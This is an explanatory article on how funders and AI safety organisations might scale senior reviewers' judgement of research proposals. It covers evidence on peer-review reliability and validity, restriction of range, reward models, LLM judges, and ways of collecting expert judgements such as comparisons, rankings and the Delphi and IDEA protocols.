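# Scaling expert judgement of research proposals: reward models, peer review and prediction markets

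## Why a few people end up judging too many proposals

Research funders, laboratories and training programmes choose what to support by reading proposals, which are plans for research. They ask experienced researchers for an opinion and mostly act on it. Large public funders such as the US National Institutes of Health distribute most of their money this way, through a process called peer review. This works as long as the reviewers can keep up with the number of proposals. *Senior reviewers* are the few people whose judgement of proposals an organisation trusts enough to act on. Scaling expert judgement means using their opinions to assess more proposals than they could read, often with a model fitted to opinions they have already given.

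### Why so few people qualify

Judging a proposal takes what researchers call research taste. *TastyBench*, which tries to measure taste in language models, defines it as the intuitions and good judgement that guide a researcher when a decision has no obvious right answer. It divides taste into strategic taste, which is used to choose a problem, and tactical taste, which is used to choose how to approach it. A reviewer needs both, because a proposal can fail if its question is dull or if its method would not answer a good question.

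People seem to acquire research taste mainly by doing research for years, and nobody has a reliable way to teach it faster. It also transfers poorly between fields. An excellent chemist, or even a machine learning engineer, may have no useful opinion on a proposal about the internal workings of neural networks. So only a handful of specialists are qualified to judge any given proposal, and some of them are applying for the same money. Their employers would also usually prefer that they spend the time on research.

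Slow feedback narrows the pool further. A reviewer who backs a five-year grant waits five years to find out whether she was right, and she often learns nothing about the proposals she turned down, because the work never happened or happened in some other form. With so few outcomes, an organisation can hardly tell a good judge from a confident one, so it relies on reputation and keeps choosing the same people. The wait can be even longer in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) observe in *TASTE* that work on misaligned AI often involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet.

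### The load on a public funder

The number of proposals to judge can grow quickly, as it has at the European Research Council, the EU body that funds projects researchers propose themselves in any field. Its Starting Grants generally give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years. *ERC Starting Grants 2026 Statistics* (2026) records 4,807 proposals and 421 grants for the 2026 round, a success rate of about 8.8 percent. The next call closed on 14 October 2026 with 7,710 proposals, a rise of 60.4 percent. Both figures come from *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* in The Brussels Times, which got the count from the Council through the European Commission, and the rise matches the Council's total for the 2026 round. The two preceding calls had already brought rises of 22 and 13 percent.

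Meanwhile, the planned budget fell from €705 million to €594 million, enough for roughly 373 grants, according to ERR News in *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. That would fund about one applicant in 20. The share may rise, since on 3 December the Commission's president announced another €700 million for the Council, part of it for early-career grants, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU*.

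Each application has a five-page part on the idea and a seven-page part on the method, according to the physics institute ICTP in *ERC publishes Work Programme 2027*. Reading only the part on the idea for every applicant would mean reading 38,550 pages.

Part of the jump comes from wider eligibility rules. The Council used to accept applicants between two and seven years after their doctorate, and it now accepts them from graduation up to ten years after. But Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers and were not affected by that change, also drew 37 percent more proposals in 2026 than in 2024. Mari Moora, a vice rector at the University of Tartu and a former member of a Council panel, told ERR News that AI is a major factor, and that in the latest round she read many more applications that looked largely machine-written. They looked that way to her because they were uninteresting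 and lacked original ideas. People also write such applications without AI, so her view is best taken as an experienced reader's impression.

*When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, a preprint on another EU scheme, the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, reports that only about 5 percent of proposals now score below the scheme's 70 percent quality threshold, down from about 20 percent in earlier years. The drop coincides with the spread of large language models (LLMs), which suggests but doesn't prove that LLMs caused it. If they did, reviewers have lost most of their easy rejections and must spend their time distinguishing between proposals that all look good. Moora, by contrast, found the machine-written applications easy to mark down.

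Better judgement can change who gets grants, but even perfect judgement would leave some good work unfunded. According to the European Research Council's *Annual report ERC activities achievements 2025* (2026), 40 percent of top-rated applications go unfunded. Kristiina Tõnnisson, who heads the Estonian Research Council, told ERR News that three evaluators for every project already take "an enormous amount of resources". Funders are considering fewer reviews, lotteries and AI ranking. In one British cybersecurity call, AI removed half the applications before any person saw them, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

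### Is evaluation the bottleneck in AI safety research?

AI safety has fewer reviewers. Informal guesses put the number of people able to assess the more ambitious alignment proposals somewhere between ten and a few dozen. Meanwhile, language models can now draft research plans in bulk. Baig and colleagues had one write all the proposals for their benchmark, which tests whether models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers do (the best model managed 60 percent agreement, against an estimated 77 percent for the researchers). *IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger exercise covering four research areas, used six models to produce more than 90,000 proposals. At half an hour each, one person would need 45,000 hours to read them, or more than twenty working years. Nobody needs to read them all, but a plausible proposal now takes almost no effort to write, while a senior person still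 needs as much time as before to read one.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives the fullest argument that judgement is the constraint. He argues that a research task is easier to automate when its output is easy to check, its specification is clear, feedback is fast, training data is plentiful and it combines few domains. Running a specified experiment does well on most of these criteria, but formalisation and deciding which directions matter do badly. Formalisation means turning a vague worry such as "deceptive alignment" into a question precise enough to test. A model can offer twenty candidate formalisations, but a person still has to see which of them captures the worry. Africa concludes that senior researchers with good taste become more valuable as execution takes less effort. In March 2026, he expected no step change in formalisation within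 18 months.

His evidence is weaker than his argument, as he partly concedes. Three of his team's five research agendas explicitly lack the right crisp questions, which suggests that extra labour would not help them much. On strategic judgement, he mostly cites tasks that laboratories had not claimed to automate, but the absence of such claims is weak evidence in a field that moves this fast. Baig and colleagues reach a similar view with a shorter argument. They argue that some proposals are far more important or tractable than others and that a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time, so a small improvement in choosing is worth the effort.

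Some people who follow AI safety grantmaking doubt this. They think funders lack good projects more than they lack people to assess them, and that leading researchers in interpretability (the study of how models work internally) get fewer requests to review funding proposals than they could handle. If they are right, imitating those researchers' judgement would free up time that funders aren't asking for. A reasonable reply is that researchers write the proposals that existing funders reward, so if the most demanding judges have no say over money, few people will write for them, and the shortage of judging will look like a shortage of ideas. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving such judges a budget and seeing what proposals arrive.

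*IdeaTaste* also supports the doubters. The benchmark compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In blinded expert review, the model-written proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on expected success, and those built on ideas that no human paper shared did worst. This suggests that a better filter would often just pick the best of a weak batch. The benchmark's matching score rewards resemblance to published work, which is not the same as merit, but the expert review does not depend on that score. The experts found the smallest gap in presentation, which complicates the doubters' case because a weak plan takes longer to reject when it is well written.

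Africa also records other dissent, from some optimists he consulted who think strategic judgement may turn out to be unnecessary because independent lines of ordinary technical evidence could take its place. The same note cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, on both sides. He called a lack of taste about what to pursue the primary bottleneck, but also described a key shortage of capable people to carry out the work.

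Much of the disagreement over whether evaluation is a bottleneck probably comes from people considering different kinds of proposals. Some subfields may well produce only a modest number of human-written safety proposals, and the doubters could be right about those. The case for a bottleneck is much stronger for machine-written proposals, because their supply is almost unlimited and the good ones are hard to spot.

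### Proxies, and what makes a judgement good

A *proxy* is anything easier to obtain that is used in place of the senior reviewers' judgement. Citation counts, market prices and trained models can all serve as proxies.

A *reward model* is a model trained on people's ratings or choices to score new items. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where the score serves as the reward for training another model. The scores can also be used to rank proposals.

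An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model that scores or compares proposals using a set of criteria it is given, without training on particular reviewers' judgements. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), four such models scored 70 proposals from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, then ranked the proposals that addressed the same research question, and the researchers compared the results with those of a human panel. Any taste an LLM judge has comes from its general training and its instructions, whereas a reward model can pick up the habits and prejudices of the four or five people whose opinion the organisation wants.

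Reviewers can score each proposal, or they can make *pairwise comparisons*, choosing the better of two proposals. Comparisons avoid the problem that two reviewers who think equally well of a proposal may give it different scores.

*Reliability* is how much repeated or independent judgements of the same proposal agree. *Validity* is how well a judgement predicts the value the research turns out to have. If two reviewers both overrate proposals written in fluent English, their judgements can have high reliability but low validity. Judgements rarely have high validity but low reliability, because an opinion that changes with the reviewer's mood cannot predict much about the research.

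### Three targets

A proxy can be designed to predict what the reviewer says now, what she would say after careful study, or how the research turns out. These three targets are easy to confuse because they roughly agree on most proposals.

Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a proposal to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no established dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news business, so the researcher might spend the first year creating the conditions for the research. A rival proposal on a widely used English-language system already has data and early results, and a panel could reasonably call it more feasible.

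Suppose a senior reviewer spends half an hour on the small-language proposal and marks it 2 out of 5, which is her present verdict. She then spends twelve hours on it. She calls a broadcaster, learns that it would share its archive, works out that measures from a related language would apply to this one, and raises the mark to 4. The funder funds the proposal because of the higher mark. In the second year the broadcaster scraps the news system, and the findings are of little use to anyone. The proposal's eventual value is low, but no amount of study beforehand would have revealed that.

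A proxy trained on half-hour marks would learn to reject such proposals. Trattner and LaRosa point out that when human panels have this habit, the language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A proxy trained on twelve-hour marks would learn to back such proposals. A proxy trained on outcomes would give this proposal a low value, partly through bad luck, and would have no outcome for most of the proposals the funder rejected.

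The targets also differ in how long they take to collect. Present verdicts take minutes, considered ones take hours or days, and outcomes take years, so nearly everyone who builds a proxy starts with present verdicts. A quick opinion can differ from a considered one for mundane reasons. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements between their researchers arose because one of them had misread the proposal the first time. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* doubted that the set-up allowed enough resources for "a considered opinion". A proxy that matches quick opinions well may still be useful, but the match is little evidence that it picks good research.

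### A worked case

A hypothetical funder receives 1,000 proposals and can fund 50, the same one-in-20 rate that Starting Grant applicants faced under the October budget. Its four senior reviewers have 30 hours each and need half an hour to read a proposal, so their 120 hours allow 240 readings.

Reading every proposal once would take 500 hours, and giving each one three readers, as in Estonia, would take 1,500. The reviewers have time for 240 readings, enough to cover 240 proposals once or 80 proposals three times. Suppose they draw 240 at random, read each once and never make a mistake. On average, they will read only 12 of the 50 best proposals (24 percent), and the other 38 will be rejected unread. If the funder wants considered verdicts, which take twelve hours each, the reviewers can deliver only ten.

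## How reliable expert judgement of research is

An organisation that wants a model to copy its senior reviewers' judgement needs to know how consistent that judgement is. If an equally qualified reviewer would have given a proposal a different mark, part of what the model learns from the first mark is noise. The direct way to measure this is to have two groups judge the same work separately and see how often they agree. The best-known tests come from a conference that judges finished papers. Proposals are probably harder to judge, since the reviewer has no results to look at.

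### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 it sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), by that year's programme chairs, reports on the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26 percent. People on a forecasting site had guessed that the committees would disagree on about 30 percent.

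The conference rejects most papers, so the committees would often agree on rejections by luck, which makes their overall disagreement look mild. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would disagree on 37.5 percent of them. Agreement was much worse on accepted papers, where each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. This figure is rough because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also accept between 38 percent and a little over 60 percent of the papers the first accepted.

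The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) covers 882 papers that were each reviewed by two committees, neither of which knew about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23 percent, compared with the 35 percent expected from a lottery), and as before, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 23 percent figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those papers raises the disagreement rate to 27 percent, though both committees would probably have rejected most of them.

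Some of these disagreements were close. The disagreement rate falls to 16 percent if a rejection that the committee marked as borderline counts as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance, and a borderline acceptance counts as agreeing with a rejection. But in 24 cases, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 for talks and other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance. The picks also took into account interest to a broad audience, so they may be more subjective than scores. Still, a funder that backs one proposal in 20 has to be about as selective, and Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Their survey of authors also found that co-authors disagreed about a third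 of the time on which of their joint papers was better, which can't be explained by careless reviewing.

Scores keep more information than yes-or-no decisions. In 2014, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. In 2021, it was 0.575 before the reviewers' discussion and 0.586 after, so discussion hardly brought the committees closer.

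### How much of a score comes from the reviewer

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's view of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they removed harshness, about half of the variation in a single score came from the paper and half from the reviewer's own opinion of it, so one reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.50.

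The estimate of 0.50 for a single reviewer's reliability is probably too high. Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out some of their individual opinions, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the resulting reliability: if one score has reliability r, the average of k independent scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With three reviewers at 0.50 each, the averages should correlate at 0.75 across committees. The observed correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of only about 0.29. The 0.50 estimate may be inflated because reviewers on the same committee talked to each other and adjusted their scores, which would make them agree more than independent reviewers do.

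Simulated grant panels show this effect more clearly. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers in their scores or written critiques, and concluded that the result depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research in it. An earlier presentation of the project, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), reported agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was slightly below zero. An organisation that records only a panel's agreed mark can therefore easily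 overestimate how reliable that mark is.

Reviewers can also appear to disagree because the applications are all about equally good. That explanation is less likely in a later experiment, because half of its 48 NIH proposals had won funding and half had not. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three of the proposals. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken 12 reviewers.

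Reliability looks better in real funders' records, though still not good. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found average intraclass correlations between 0.50 and 0.65. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, and researchers usually call 0.75 good. Earlier studies that they cite found 0.17 to 0.37 for single reviewers at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder. With single-reviewer figures that low, funders would need to average the scores of between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. The new figures seem to measure the reliability of scores averaged over several reviewers. If so, they agree with the earlier ones, because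 the Norwegian applications had between four and five reviews each on average, and averaging that many reviews at 0.26 would give about 0.6.

There is at least one apparent exception. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* raised doubts about the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, but *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports very high agreement among the scheme's reviewers in earlier years, even before they met. The latter suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. If nearly every proposal is good, reviewers give similar marks but can still rank the proposals quite differently, which matters to a funder choosing the best few.

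### Why reviewers differ

Adjusting for harsh reviewers would have removed little of the disagreement in Norway, where Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable reviewer tendencies explained only 3 percent of it. Differences between applications explained about 24 percent, since some applications divide any group of readers, and their model left 55 percent unexplained. Specialists picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

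Reviewers probably disagree partly because their attitudes to risk differ. In *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, Gallo and Schmaling showed 605 experienced reviewers mock comments on an invented proposal and asked for a score. Each person scored a version with no special risk and a version with an inexperienced investigator, no pilot studies, or both. The risky versions got much worse scores, and those scores varied more. The reviewers saw the same stated weaknesses, so they must have differed over how much these weaknesses mattered. People may be harsher when nobody's grant is at stake, but the spread in scores is still evidence that reviewers weigh risk differently.

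Whether reviewers disagree because of consistent preferences or random error affects what a trained model should copy. A reviewer who consistently backs risky work has a preference that a model could learn, and an organisation might have hired her for it. If she marks the same proposal differently on Monday and Thursday, she is adding error. Hesselberg and colleagues use the terms *pattern noise* for a reviewer's particular reaction to certain kinds of proposal and *occasion noise* for day-to-day variation. If two reviewers each mark a proposal once, we can't tell which kind of noise made their marks differ. To separate the two, the same person has to mark some proposals twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the first mark.

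### Do higher scores go with better research?

Reliable scores can still have low validity, so seven years later Cortes and Lawrence checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which they could not distinguish from zero. For the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

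Answers to other questions on the review form correlated more strongly with citations. The correlation was 0.16 for reviewers' yes-or-no guess about whether an accepted paper might have a major impact, and 0.25 for their confidence in their own review. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers also get more citations. They acknowledge that citations are a crude measure of value, because citations miss things like use in industry. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but bad at spotting strong ones.

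Grant reviewers also agree more about poor applications than about top ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications deserved funding, but on only 33 to 35 percent of the top ones. Part of that gap arises because few scores clear a strict threshold, so two reviewers are more likely to agree by chance on "no" than on "yes".

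Two well-known papers on NIH grants appear to contradict each other. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015, annotated in *Does peer review choose the best science?*), Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether reviewers' scores predict a grant's results beyond what the applicant's record shows, and found that better scores did go with better results. They paid special attention to highly influential work, because a few discoveries account for much of the value of research. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) re-analysed the same data, concentrating on grants in the 20th percentile or better, and titled their paper *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*.

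The two analyses can both be right. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, summarise them as showing that panels' rankings predict results among the top proposals, but only weakly near the payline, the score at which funding stops. Li and Agha's result supports using peer review to sort a wide range of applications, while Fang and colleagues' result is more relevant to a funder choosing between proposals at the 8th and 12th percentiles.

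### Only funded proposals have outcomes

The NIH papers also share a problem, called *restriction of range*, with nearly all research on whether reviewers choose well. A funder sees results only for the proposals it funded, and those all had high scores. When the scores in a sample are so similar, they can't explain much of the difference in results, even if scores predict results well across all applicants.

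The hypothetical funder from the previous section, with 1,000 proposals and 50 grants, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose its reviewers score every proposal, the scores have a correlation of 0.4 with how valuable the research would turn out to be, and the funder supports the top 50. If scores and values are normally distributed, the correlation among those 50 is only about 0.16, which the funder could not distinguish from zero with 50 results. It might well conclude, wrongly, that its reviewers have no judgement.

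Restriction of range also explains part of the NeurIPS result, because the accepted papers covered a narrower band of scores than the rejected ones. On the same bell-curve assumptions, and if the conference accepted papers strictly by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence found 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. So reviewers were probably somewhat worse at ranking strong papers than weak ones, but by less than the gap between 0.05 and 0.22 suggests.

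Franzoni and colleagues tried to correct for the problem. They obtained 16,636 reviews of 5,769 proposals, both funded and rejected, to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They first estimated how likely each proposal was to win funding, then used that estimate to adjust the relation between scores and results among the funded proposals. This method requires a variable that affects whether a proposal is funded but not how good the research is. They used the number of proposals the reviewer had to score that month, which ranged from 1 to 189, on the theory that busy reviewers give noisier scores. If busy months also brought weaker proposals, the correction would be inaccurate.

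They also used a language model to measure how close each reviewer's own publications were to the proposal, and counted the closest quarter of matches as expert reviews. The scores of all reviewers combined predicted later results weakly or not at all. Only experts' scores were reliable predictors, and a score one fifth lower in the ranking went with 20 percent fewer publications and 63 percent fewer citations. This could also explain the weak results at other funders, since those studies used panels' collective rankings, which mix expert and non-expert judgements.

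Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding, but their scores were no better at predicting results. An organisation choosing whose judgement to copy should therefore be wary of reputation and look for people who work on each proposal's subject, since an expert on one proposal may not be an expert on the next.

The experts' low scores were more accurate than non-experts' low scores, but their top scores were less accurate. Experts may overrate the importance of their own field, or they may be promoting it deliberately. The pattern could also come from which proposals they scored. The funded proposals that experts had scored did worse on average, which by itself would make high scores look too generous and low scores look accurate, and the statistical controls may not have removed all of this effect. If the bias is real, adding more experts won't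 correct it, because averaging cancels only the errors that reviewers don't share.

### The most a proxy can achieve

Unreliable reviewers also limit how well any proxy can appear to perform. We can treat a reviewer's score as the sum of a stable part, which is either her own settled opinion or the opinion reviewers share, and an error that nobody could predict from the proposal. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the stable part. A perfect proxy would reproduce only the stable part, so the highest correlation any proxy can have with the score is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.36, the maximum is 0.6.

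People often compare proposals in pairs, so a useful measure of agreement is how often the proxy and the reviewer score the same one higher. For two proposals drawn at random, and bell-shaped scores with correlation r, the probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.6 gives about 70 percent. A second human reviewer would agree with the first less often than the perfect proxy does, because she makes errors of her own. Her scores would have a correlation of 0.36 with the first reviewer's, which gives 62 percent.

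| Reliability of the score | Highest possible correlation | Agreement with a perfect proxy | Agreement with a second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 65% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 70% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 83% | 77% |

A model that agrees with a reviewer 68 percent of the time may be close to perfect or quite poor, depending on how reliable the reviewer is. A model can match a reviewer better than her colleagues do without having better taste than them. Better test data raises the highest agreement a model can reach. For example, if single reviewers' scores have a reliability of 0.36, the average of four has a reliability of 0.69, and a perfect model would agree with that average on about 81 percent of random pairs.

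The limit on how well a proxy can correlate with reviewers' scores depends on what counts as error. If the reliability of 0.36 came from comparing different reviewers, the remaining 0.64 of the variance includes each reviewer's lasting preferences. A model trained on one reviewer's scores can learn her preferences and exceed a correlation of 0.6 when tested on her scores, up to a limit set by how consistently she scores the same proposal. The 0.6 limit applies to a proxy for the opinion reviewers share.

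The conversion to percentages fails when pairs are chosen for their wide gaps in score, as people building a test often do to avoid arguments over near ties. The proxy with a correlation of 0.6 would agree with the reviewer about 86 percent of the time on pairs she scored two standard deviations apart, but only about 60 percent of the time on pairs half a standard deviation apart. Agreement between humans also rises with the gap, so the 77 percent that Baig and colleagues estimated for AI safety researchers matches a correlation of 0.75 only if the pairs were random. The conversion is also less accurate for scales with few steps, because they produce many ties and the formula assumes none.

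### Should a funder hide the scores?

In response to the weakness of scores, NIH (2026) proposed in a notice of 14 August 2026 to stop reporting a panel's final score and instead place each application in one of three bands: "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter and "not discussed" for the rest. Panels would still vote and NIH would still calculate the score, but applicants, program staff, institute leaders and advisory councils would see the band instead, along with the written critiques and the assigned reviewers' marks on individual criteria.

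NIH argues that scores have "imperfect discriminative ability" and get too much weight. Without them, it says, staff would read the critiques more carefully and balance merit against priorities and budgets. It adds that the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Energy and Agriculture already report results this way. The proposal follows a strategy, announced in November 2025, under which NIH's institutes may no longer fund by payline alone.

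The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) asked NIH to withdraw the plan. It argues that the final score is the only result that records the whole panel's votes after discussion, and that imperfect information is "far more useful than none". FASEB, a federation of biology societies, wants NIH to first publish an analysis of the effects, and to report the bands alongside the scores and keep a record that others can audit. A legal summary (Mondaq, 2026) mentions the risk that people will see funding decisions as political.

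The reliability figures support NIH on small differences between applications and its critics on large ones. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog, gives the example of applications at the 2nd and 23rd percentiles, both of which NIH would label "most competitive". The first would also come out ahead in the average verdict of many panels about 82 percent of the time if panel scores have a reliability of 0.5, and 68 percent of the time if the reliability is only 0.2. For applications at the 8th and 10th percentiles, the figure is about 53 percent at the higher reliability, so a payline between them separates them little better than chance. But NIH's label would hide both differences and create a new arbitrary line at the 25th percentile.

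The width of the top band matters because money is so short. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, puts the overall success rate at about 13 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about 20. At that rate, NIH would have to turn down roughly half of the top band, and program staff would choose which half without the panel's ranking. DrugMonkey has seen grants go to applications whose scores could not have been outstanding, and suspects that staff already choose this way to some extent. DrugMonkey also asks, half-seriously, whether reviewers should start praising applications in the administration's favourite phrases if scores stop counting. Critiques written to sway program staff would be less useful to applicants and to anyone who later trained a model on them.

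Removing the score leaves the decision to program staff, and NIH's notice gives no evidence that their choices are more reliable than a panel's, or better at predicting results. AIBS recommends a pilot if NIH goes ahead, which could test this. Two groups of staff could choose from the same applications, one with the scores and one without, much as the two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers.

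## Collecting judgements from the few experts

The hypothetical funder's four reviewers have 120 hours between them. To train a model on their opinions, the funder must use some of those hours to collect judgements. It can ask for marks or comparisons, let the reviewers talk to each other or keep them apart, and spread their reading over many proposals or concentrate it on a few. These choices matter a good deal because one reviewer's mark is so unreliable.

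### Scores or comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could check both kinds of answer in the same way. For distances between cities, people's numbers put 46 percent of pairs in the wrong order, while 17 percent of direct comparisons were wrong. Comparisons had fewer errors and took less time on all seven tasks.

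These workers were not experts, and the advantage of comparing over scoring was smallest on the task most like judging a proposal, which was evaluating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance. On that task, they disagreed with each other 29 percent of the time when comparing and 31 percent when scoring.

A comparison also carries less information than a score, because it doesn't record how much better the preferred item is. Shah and colleagues calculate the error under each method. If n scores are spread evenly over d items, the average squared error in an item's estimated quality is dσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in one score. The error from comparisons shrinks with n in the same way, but with a different noise variance and constant factor. So comparisons are more accurate only if they are sufficiently less noisy, and the practical advice is to try both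 methods on a few items with known answers. Proposals have no known answers, but a funder could check which method produces more agreement among its reviewers.

Proposals also take much longer to read than taglines. A reviewer who has spent half an hour on each of two proposals can score both and compare them in another minute. If she ranks 12 proposals, her ranking implies 66 pairwise comparisons, though these are far from independent.

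The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a public funder, collected both grades and rankings in one funding programme from 2014 to 2017. Reviewers graded the applications assigned to them, software sorted the applications by grade, and the reviewers then adjusted the order and broke ties. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 3,156 applications. In the first stage, which assessed the applicant, reliability was 0.59 for rankings and 0.54 for grades. In the second, which assessed the research programme, it was 0.38 for rankings and 0.25 for grades.

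This is weaker evidence for ranking than it looks, because each reviewer's ranking started from her own grades. Converting ranks to percentiles also removes differences in harshness between reviewers, but a funder could remove those from the grades with simple arithmetic. The conversion also assumes that every reviewer got an equally good batch of applications. Ranking did add some information, though, because reviewers had to break ties for about 30 percent of their applications.

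Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to grant review assessments*, recommend asking each reviewer to score proposals and then rank their top few. In one of their invented examples, 16 reviewers score three proposals from 0 (best) to 4. Two of the proposals tie with an average of 0.5, yet all 16 reviewers rank the same one first. The funder needs the rankings to see this preference and the scores to see how close the two proposals are. Their statistical model, the Mallows-Binomial, estimates a single quality for each proposal from the scores and rankings together, and puts the favourite ahead by a tiny margin. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) applies the same model to real panel data, where converting the scores to ranks made the top places less certain because the ranks no longer showed the size of the gaps.

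### One mark or several

Separate marks for importance, feasibility and originality show why a reviewer liked a proposal. They also let a funder that changes its priorities reweight old judgements without asking for new ones.

Marks on single criteria are noisier than overall grades. In the Canadian data, the overall grade for the applicant had a reliability of 0.54, while the individual criteria ranged from 0.50 for productivity to 0.35 for vision, which is probably the closest of them to research taste. For the research programme, every criterion had a reliability between 0.12 and 0.23. Adding up several marks makes an overall grade more reliable because some of their errors cancel.

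Reviewers' marks on the different criteria were also closely correlated. Tamblyn and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently several marks move together) of 0.91 for the four applicant criteria, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between any two. Strong applicants may be strong in every respect, but reviewers may also form one general impression and mark each criterion to match. A funder can probably get most of the benefit by asking for an overall mark, marks on one or two criteria it expects to use separately, and a written reason.

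### When to let reviewers talk

The *Delphi method* is an early attempt to get the benefits of discussion without the social pressure of a meeting. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between them. The experts stay anonymous to each other, see a statistical summary of the group's answers after each round, and answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four rounds, in which anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers has to defend or reconsider it.

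*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions usually converge over the rounds. That could be because people correct their mistakes, or because those with unusual views get tired of defending them. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

The newer *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) doesn't require the experts to agree. Each expert first makes a private estimate. The group then discusses the reasons behind the estimates with a facilitator, everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. It suggests holding back background material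 until after the first estimate, since experts may anchor on it. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial on natural resource management in which pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones and the discussion step improved them further.

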